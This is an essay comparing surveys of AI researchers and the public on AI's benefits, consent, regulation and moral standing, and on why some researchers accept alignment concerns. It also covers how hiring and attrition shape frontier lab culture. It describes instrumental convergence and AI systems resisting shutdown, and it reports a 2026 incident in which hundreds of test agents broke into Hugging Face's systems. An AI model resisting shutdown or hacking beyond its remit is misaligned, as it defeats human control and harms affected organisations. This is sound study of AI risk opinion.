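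Beliefs about the technology's future divided researchers more sharply. About half of them thought that artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 per cent named hype. Of those who didn't think it inevitable, 1 per cent named existential risk or alignment and 10 per cent named hype. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI seems to make some researchers more worried and others more eager. Tech Brew reports that 29 per cent of all the researchers wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40 per cent did not.

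In Bao's survey, conservative scientists saw somewhat more benefit and less risk in AI than liberal ones did. With each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale of economic views, the odds that a scientist was a sceptic rather than ambivalent were about a quarter lower, and the difference was similar for social views. These links were weaker than the link between seeing benefits in AI and believing that science is the best way to understand the world.

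The scientists leaned liberal on average, scoring 2.2 out of 5 on social issues and 2.6 on economic ones. If liberal scientists are more worried, this lean should make the field slightly more cautious, so politics would not explain the field's optimism about AI.

### Consent

Surveys disagree about how far AI researchers and the public differ on the value question of whether a company may train a model on someone's writing or photographs without asking. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31 per cent of practitioners and 4 per cent of the public said companies should be able to train on publicly available material, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Sixty-four per cent of practitioners and 90 per cent of the public were against it.

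The London survey found almost no gap between researchers and the public on what data companies should be allowed to train AI on. About a quarter of the researchers thought companies should be free to use any publicly available text or images, while 47 per cent of those in universities and 43 per cent of those in industry said companies should need the creator's explicit permission. In a 2023 poll of the British public, 20 per cent would have allowed any public data and 37 per cent would have required permission. Both of the public's figures are lower only because 25 per cent answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission and just over a quarter would have allowed any public data.

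Similar shares of practitioners in the two surveys favoured free use, at 31 per cent and about 25 per cent, but the public samples differed more, at 4 per cent and 20 per cent. People who answer a survey about AI on Reddit may have unusually strong feelings about companies using their posts, and the wording of the questions also differed. The gap in Loakman and Lin's survey therefore probably exaggerates the disagreement between practitioners and the public.

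When O'Donovan and colleagues made people choose between accuracy and explanation, researchers put less weight than the public on having AI systems explain their decisions. Someone an algorithm has turned down for a loan has an obvious reason to want an explanation, while a researcher may be thinking of how much accuracy would be lost.

### Who should decide

American experts and the public were about equally likely to want more say over how AI is used in their own lives (57 and 55 per cent), according to McClain and colleagues. Both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, the Pew Research Center reported. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a later survey in which majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little.

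In Bao's survey, 76 per cent of AI scientists said that citizens should have a say in developing AI regulations. On average, the scientists tended to disagree that scientists know best what is good for the public (2.5 on a 5-point scale) and that existing rules for AI applications were sufficient (2.2). In the London survey, two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

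People can agree that there should be more regulation but disagree about what it should do. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found larger differences when they asked about particular rules. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults about AI systems that might one day have experiences of their own, such as pleasure, pain or sight. Sixty-six per cent of the public wanted governments to regulate this area immediately. The researchers were split, with 41 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against. Two thirds of the researchers opposed a government ban on such systems, while the public was divided.

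AI researchers and the public have differed for some time in how much they trust particular institutions. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, well before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI. The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations most to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. An earlier report of these results, which Bao cites, found that the American public trusted the military more than the researchers did.

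These researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military uses, especially logistics. A strong majority thought that AI safety research should be a priority and that machine learning institutions should review papers for potential harms before publication. Such reviews would leave much of the judgement to the profession, and the public may not be comfortable with that. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on American surveys from 2023 to 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences.

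### The moral standing of AI

Dreksler and colleagues used "subjective experience" to mean having perceptions and feelings of one's own. Many philosophers think that anything with such experience deserves some moral consideration. Researchers and the public gave similar forecasts of whether AI would have it. The typical (median) researcher put the chance that an AI system already had subjective experience at 1 per cent, and the typical member of the public put it at 5 per cent. Their estimates of the chance that one would have it by 2100 were 70 and 60 per cent respectively.

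Both AI researchers and the public would typically give an AI system some moral consideration once they were about two thirds confident that it had experiences. Both groups gave little support to civil rights for AI systems, such as voting, and both were divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for their own sake.

The public and researchers disagreed more about whether anyone should build such a system. Forty-one per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build one, and 31 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 17 per cent agreed and 59 per cent disagreed. Part of this gap arises because more of the public thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (59 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of researchers). That difference is much smaller than the one over building them, so researchers may also be less willing to accept limits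 on what they can study.

Loakman and Lin found practitioners more open than the public to the idea that AI can think and be conscious, though most people in both groups rejected it. Their question was about AI's present abilities and combined thinking with consciousness, so an engineer might say yes because a model solves problems, without believing that it feels anything.

### What else could explain the gap

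All of these surveys are cross-sectional, so they can't show whether optimists go into AI or people become optimistic after entering the field. Other factors could also explain the difference.

One is that the samples don't match.

| Survey | AI group | Public group |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors in 92 countries, 2024 | British adults, 2023 |
| Bao | 2,352 authors in the US, 2022 | 2,700 US adults, 2020 |
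| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 experts in the US, 2024 | 5,410 US adults, 2024 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 authors in leading venues, 2024 | 825 US adults, 2024 |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 practitioners, mostly in Europe, 2025 | 212 people, mostly in Europe, 2025 |

The London survey compared AI researchers worldwide with the public of one country, and attitudes to AI vary between countries. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the answers of researchers based in Britain with those of the rest and found no substantial differences on the major issues. The Pew surveys avoid this problem because the experts and the public lived in the same country and answered in the same year. They still found a 52-point gap on personal benefit, so differences between countries can't be the main reason for the disagreement over benefits.

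Gender doesn't explain much either. Seventy-nine per cent of Bao's scientists were men, compared with about half of the American public. If men in the public also rate AI's benefits 0.2 points higher than women do, the scientists' higher share of men would account for about 0.06 points of an average gap of roughly one point. The gender difference among the public would have to be very large to explain most of the gap.

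Researchers' greater knowledge is a more serious explanation. They may be more optimistic because they know about uses of AI in medicine or science that most people have never heard of. If so, better information would move the public towards the researchers' view. This fits Bao's results fairly well. The scientists saw more benefits than the public did but did not rate the harms lower, which they should have done if their knowledge had simply calmed exaggerated fears.

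However, people who understand a technology may not know how it will affect others. A computer vision researcher may know how well a model reads X-rays but have little idea whether a hospital will use it to help doctors or to employ fewer of them. The public may also know things that researchers don't, such as what it is like to argue with a chatbot about a cancelled flight.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI looks more enchanting from a distance and that the researchers closest to it are more uncertain. That may be true when researchers are compared with company executives and well-known commentators. It doesn't fit the public, who were further from AI than researchers but less enchanted by it and more likely to say they didn't know.

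Financial interest could also explain the difference. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may favour free use of training data because it would help them develop products faster and advance in well-paid careers, while many other people see AI as a threat to their jobs. A programmer and a translator could have the same values and knowledge and still answer differently about whether AI will be good for them. Financial interest could especially affect answers to Pew's question on personal benefit, since experts who expected to gain from AI may have been right.

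Researchers in companies and universities had similar views on training data, with 43 per cent and 47 per cent respectively in favour of requiring explicit permission. If money were the main influence, one would expect the company researchers to be much more permissive. But this is a weak test, because university researchers also need data and grants, and many could take an industry job later. The company researchers could also have been working on anything from fraud detection to frontier models, so we can infer little from their answers about frontier labs in particular.

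About 30 per cent of Loakman and Lin's public sample, some 64 people, worked in technology but not in AI. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the sample, which might mean that optimism about AI is linked to working on AI rather than to working in technology generally. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Low response rates

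Most of the researchers invited to take these surveys did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were about 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 they invited. Bao reports a response rate of 8 per cent, and Dreksler and colleagues report 6.2 per cent.

Non-response could bias the results in either direction. Worried researchers may be keener to answer, but so may enthusiasts who want to defend their work and people who think the risks are exaggerated. Staff at companies with strict rules on outside communication may not answer.

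In the London survey, 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but the true share could differ if these researchers were more or less likely than their colleagues to respond. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be about 5 per cent, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 17 per cent. They would have to be only about a quarter as likely to respond for the true share to reach the British public's 28 per cent. So non-response probably doesn't account for the whole gap in optimism, although it could change its size a good deal.

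Bias can distort small percentages proportionally more. In the survey, 3.4 per cent named existential risk as their main worry, but under the same assumptions the true share of AI researchers could be anywhere between 1.7 and 6.6 per cent. Even at 6.6 per cent, existential risk would rank behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation, provided the bias affected only people worried about existential risk.

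Bao looked for non-response bias by comparing people who replied to the first email with those who replied only after one, two or three reminders, since late respondents probably resemble people who never respond. The groups were similar in age, gender and attention to the news, although there were more engineers among those who answered last. This is reassuring about who took part, but Bao did not report comparing the groups' opinions of AI, and scientists who replied after a third reminder may still be very different from those who never replied.

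Dreksler and colleagues tried to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of replies from people with strong views on machine consciousness. Their invitations said only that the survey was about AI, and they paid researchers the equivalent of 50 dollars. Even so, about 94 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation did not take part.

The public samples have their own biases. Pew draws its panel from a national random sample of home addresses, which is about the best method for a survey of this kind. Dreksler and colleagues recruited the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They matched the sample to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but Prolific users are probably more comfortable with technology than most people. That could make the public's views look closer to the researchers' than they are.

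## Are technically trained people less open to alignment concerns?

Computer scientists were among the first to warn that machines might escape human control. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. More recently, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, have warned that it could endanger civilisation. Yet only about 3 per cent of the researchers in the London survey named existential risk as their main worry, and 4 per cent named alignment and control.

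The contrast is partly an illusion, because a few famous people can hold a view that most of their field doesn't share, and a researcher who takes a risk seriously may still worry more about something else. But people with very similar training do hold widely different views. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe for humanity at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, has put it below 1 per cent.

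### What researchers know about alignment

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) draws on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

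Field asked, among other things, about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on this idea. An AI system that plans railway timetables and one that searches for malaria drugs would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore resist shutdown even if it didn't fear death or dislike people.

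Only 21 per cent of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, which understates how many had. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Forty-three per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples. That describes much of what machine learning researchers do every day. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but only 21 per cent knew the theory that predicts this.

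Field found that people's answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Those who saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own. They knew more about alignment research and gave it higher priority, but knew slightly less about everyday machine learning.

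The table shows how many respondents agreed with each statement and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
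| We can always just turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The clusters overlap a good deal. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought people overstate them, at least a fifth must have held both views. These views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to study it.

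The groups hardly differed on whether advanced systems will develop self-preservation drives. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch such a system off and whether present methods lead to AGI. Many ordinary researchers seem to accept part of the alignment argument but think the danger is far off or that people could stop it. But the averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, so they are only a rough guide.

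Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence for this is thin. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But only about 26 people knew the concept, and several of them were probably safety researchers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about alignment.

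A small experiment in the same survey tested the effect of arguments more directly. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after they read it. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

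This doesn't show that arguments are useless, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large effect, about 0.85 standard deviations. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test, particularly since two thirds of respondents already knew at least a little about the alignment problem. But if ignorance were the main reason for doubt, a clear explanation by a leading computer scientist should probably have shifted opinion more.

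### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known figures on existential risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Half of the researchers who received the main question put the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 per cent or more. The average was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across four versions of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

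These figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024 but seems not to have published the results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the same question to 241 language models and still used the researchers surveyed in 2023 as its human comparison.

O'Donovan and colleagues think the survey's framing undermines its value. They object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

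Other critics made similar criticisms in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to come from an existential-risk perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

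Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to many of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. About 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Most importantly, researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5 per cent, as everyone else. These researchers are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

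That is a strong reply to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint that respondents weren't analysing the risk carefully, since some of those who gave 5 per cent couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject. They may have meant little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The wording of the question also affects the numbers. Researchers asked about human *inability to control* AI causing such a disaster gave a median of 10 per cent, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause it. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10. Another study found a much larger effect when it gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked them for odds of "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times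 lower than other people's. Grace replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that someone who means 0.0001 per cent would more naturally round it to 0 or 1 than to 5.

Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they still disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. This seems right. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of an existential catastrophe, though it tells us little about how likely one is. Its results are also compatible with the London survey, which asked researchers only for their biggest worry.

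### Why some researchers worry and others don't

AI safety specialists give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their average was 34 per cent. The lowest was 5 per cent, the same as the median researcher's answer in 2023.

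Sorting could produce this gap even if neither group knows anything the other doesn't. Suppose students meet the arguments about advanced AI early on, and those who find them persuasive move into safety work, while those who find them weak carry on with ordinary research. Each group's average then reflects who joined it. The 2026 paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an extreme example. It compared the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk with the researchers in the Expert Survey, who were asked a slightly different question. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was already 50.5 per cent.

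Sorting explains the high figures among safety researchers better than the low figures among everyone else. If 1,000 researchers put the risk at 16 per cent on average, and 20 of them who put it at 50 per cent leave for a safety institute, the institute's average will be 50 per cent, but the average among the remaining 980 will fall only to about 15.3. Academic AI safety is small compared with the whole field, as AI Impacts notes, so people leaving for it can't have lowered the field's average by much. Sorting could matter more if many worried people never entered machine learning, but nobody has surveyed the people who stayed away.

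If the sorting account is right, students who later move into safety should have been more worried than their classmates before they specialised. Testing this would require following the same people from their student years onward, which none of these surveys did.

AI Impacts found that researchers who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who had thought less. If the arguments for concern were weak and most researchers had noticed, those who had thought hardest about them should be the least worried. The result doesn't prove that the arguments are good, since people who find an argument silly tend to stop thinking about it.

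Technical training might also make people sceptical of this kind of risk. Engineers learn to prefer problems they can measure, and they can't measure a system that doesn't exist yet. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments. Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, found that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. One of Field's respondents complained that the text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

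If this account is right, technical people should be harder to persuade than equally well-informed people from other fields, and they should respond more to experiments than to thought experiments. Neither prediction has been properly tested. Field's sample had no comparison group from outside AI, and none of the texts compared an experiment with a thought experiment. The survey did find that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about everyday machine learning, but that could be because some of them were safety researchers.

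The preference for measurable problems isn't necessarily a bias, since scientists should ask for evidence before believing that a future machine will resist shutdown. But some dangers may become measurable only when it is too late to prevent them, so requiring evidence first, which works well in ordinary research, could fail here.

Finally, researchers may be sceptical because they know the systems well. People who spend their days correcting a model's mistakes have some reason to doubt that it will soon take over the world. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If close knowledge justifies doubt, the people who work most closely with the most advanced systems should worry least, and researchers should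 forecast better than outsiders.

The first prediction looks doubtful. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signers may not be typical of their colleagues, but they know the most capable systems well. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This also weakens one common reason for doubt, the belief that current methods will not lead to advanced AI.

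Forecasts offer a way to test the second prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In spring 2026, the median expert thought there was an even chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2028, and the median member of the public gave 2037. Experts were closer to the superforecasters than the public was, but expected slower progress than the superforecasters did. We won't know which group was most accurate until AI reaches that standard.

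### Who becomes an AI safety researcher

The safety community also tends to select people who accept its arguments about AI risk. Much of it grew out of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, and out of online forums such as LessWrong, where people were discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT. A typical recruit might read the arguments on a forum, attend a discussion group, win a fellowship and then take a job in the field. Someone who rejects the arguments can drop out at any stage, and few people who think AGI is a century away would start.

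Surveys of the community often recruit through the same networks. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a single fellowship. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* describes an earlier survey whose organiser wrote to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Such surveys can show what insiders think, but not how convincing newcomers find the arguments.

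Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive are part of the selection. Half of the leaders at the 2026 summit gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. In the Expert Survey, the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a more demanding standard, and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the difference is still very large. People who worry mainly about present harms such as discrimination often describe their work as AI ethics, so they are less likely to attend a summit on existential risk.

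Surveys of effective altruists have generally found that most are young, white men with left-of-centre politics. Many American technology workers also fit this description, so demographics probably explain little about why some technical people join the safety community and others don't. Moral views are a more likely explanation. Most effective altruists lean towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, and many give great weight to people who haven't been born yet.

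These values could draw people into safety work even if they think a disaster is unlikely. Two researchers might both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. One counts the loss of all future generations as part of the harm and decides that safety is the most important thing she could work on. The other thinks mainly of people alive now and chooses to work on cancer. Only the first would appear in a survey of safety researchers. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the selection comes from values like these and how much from higher estimates of the risk.

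Critics say the resulting community is intellectually closed. In a 2024 paper on the field's "epistemic culture" that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have built a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Its members meet on the same forums, take advice from the same career organisations, and enter forecasting projects and prize competitions that start from shared assumptions. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI safety research has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones that affect some people more than others.

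The worry is more serious because AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think" and that she had written one of the best pieces against the case for extinction. In the FAQ she says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she sees little reason to please any one funder. But researchers can share their funders' assumptions without trying to please anyone, and easy funding may itself be a sign that the funders like the question.

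The 2026 summit led to a similar argument. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, recommended memos promoting some of those ideas, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos received most attention, and that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Another critic thought the summit needed more of the strongest dissenters, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers.

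The leaders' answers do not look like rigid orthodoxy. Their estimates of existential risk ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. On average, they slightly favoured devoting less of the community's effort to AI systems that seize power, the field's traditional concern, and strongly favoured devoting more to the risk of people using AI to seize power. This shows real disagreement, though only among people who already agree that such risks are worth a career. The community's arguments could be right even if it were as closed as its critics think, but Ahmed and colleagues' criticism is a reason to have outsiders check them.

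### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If technical people discount alignment concerns because the arguments rest on thought experiments, an incident with logs that engineers can read should persuade more of them than another essay would.

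Opinion seems to have moved. In September, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

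That sounds like a large change from the London survey of 2024, in which 29 per cent of researchers wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40 per cent did not. But someone who rejects "as quickly as possible" may be happy with the present speed, so the two results are not directly comparable. The statement by laboratory staff shows that concern about the pace of AI was already widespread when the incidents happened, and models had become much more capable since 2024, so the new survey can't show how much of any change the incidents caused.

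The public is also uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Researchers and the public may now be closer on the pace of development than on AI's benefits, although the two surveys asked different questions.

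A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would give a clearer answer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one with experts, and it surveyed them in April and May 2026, shortly before the break-in. Their answers are mostly about how fast AI will improve, but they can be compared with the same experts' forecasts after July.

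## Who joins frontier AI labs, who leaves, and what does that do to their culture?

None of the surveys described so far sampled frontier lab staff separately, so most ideas about the labs' culture start from a general theory of how organisations develop one. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the best-known version in *The People Make the Place* (1987). He argued that an organisation's culture comes mainly from the kind of people it gathers through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, the organisation hires those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave.

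Schneider thought this makes the people in an organisation more and more alike over time. Founders matter a great deal because their goals determine who applies first. Similarity helps a young organisation because people who agree work together easily, but it becomes dangerous later, when the world changes and nobody inside sees things differently enough to notice.

In this invented example, joining and leaving both reduce the share of a lab's staff who are worried about AI risk. Of 1,000 graduates who could work at a frontier lab, 300 are worried. Five per cent of the worried graduates and 10 per cent of the rest join Lab A, so 15 of its 85 recruits, or 18 per cent, are worried. Each year, 20 per cent of the worried staff and 10 per cent of the others leave. After three years, 13 per cent of those who remain are worried.

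Lab B has a reputation for being careful and attracts 15 per cent of the worried graduates and 5 per cent of the rest. Fifty-six per cent of its recruits are worried. Even if these worried recruits leave as quickly as the worried staff at Lab A, they still make up nearly half of the group after three years.

| Stage | Lab A: worried, others | Lab A: share worried | Lab B: worried, others | Lab B: share worried |
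|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 300, 700 | 30% | 300, 700 | 30% |
| Recruits | 15, 70 | 18% | 45, 35 | 56% |
| Left after three years | 8, 51 | 13% | 23, 26 | 47% |

The rule behind the table is easiest to see with odds, the number of worried people divided by the number of others. Each step multiplies the odds by the worried group's rate divided by the others' rate. The graduates' odds are 300/700, or 0.43. Worried graduates join Lab A at half the rate of the others, so the odds halve to 0.21. Each year 80 per cent of the worried and 90 per cent of the others stay, which multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After three years the odds are 0.15, so 13 per cent of those still at the lab are worried.

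Only the ratio of the rates matters, so a lab could hire one graduate in a thousand and still end up with a very unusual staff. A large ratio in hiring can also outweigh years of small ratios in departures. At these departure rates, Lab B's original recruits would take more than nine years to return to the graduates' 30 per cent. The rule covers a single group of recruits and applies only if none of them change their minds. The staff of a lab that doubles in size every year will resemble its newest recruits much more than those who stayed from earlier years.

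### What organisational research has found

In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues tested the prediction of sameness using Myers-Briggs personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than they would by chance. But many psychologists consider the Myers-Briggs crude, and a single round of answers can't show which of the three steps produced the resemblance.

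Jennifer Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991) is more informative because it followed people over time, tracking 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Recruits whose values matched their firm's at the start settled in faster, were more satisfied and stayed longer, as Schneider's model predicts. Recruits who went through the most intensive socialisation also ended up closer to the firm's values, which is a different process from the one Schneider describes. Reilly Steel's finding that most of the change in corporate leaders' politics came from new people rather than changed minds also fits the model.

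The attrition step has weaker support. In 2005, Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson pooled 172 studies of how well people fit their work. Poor fit with the organisation had a correlation of about 0.35 with wanting to quit, but only about 0.14 with actually quitting. If half of a company's staff were badly matched and half of all staff left, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57 per cent of the badly matched left, compared with 43 per cent of the well matched. The badly matched would then fall from 50 to 43 per cent of the staff, a real but slow change. People also leave because of pay, a partner's job or a bad boss.

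Another complication is that some of the similarity among a lab's staff comes from their occupation, as Satterwhite and colleagues argued in 2009 using personality data. If programmers are alike everywhere, a lab full of programmers will look uniform even if its managers did nothing to make it so.

### Who has resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the stage where a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so he was helping to make models more capable and was not on the safety staff.

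Coxon criticised both companies. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are locked in a race. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he gave up his equity by leaving two months before the first of it would have vested.

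David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Fortune's (2026) list of people who have left AI labs includes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety; and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Military contracts have also led to resignations. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon, Fortune reported in March 2026. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over a military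 contract in July.

A list of resignations can't establish that worried people leave at a higher rate, even if it looks like Schneider's attrition step. In the invented example, Lab A loses three worried people and seven others in its first year, and journalists will write about the three. If worried people left no faster than anyone else, one or two would still leave each year, and they might still post about it. To work out the rates, we would need to know how many worried people stayed.

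### Moving between labs

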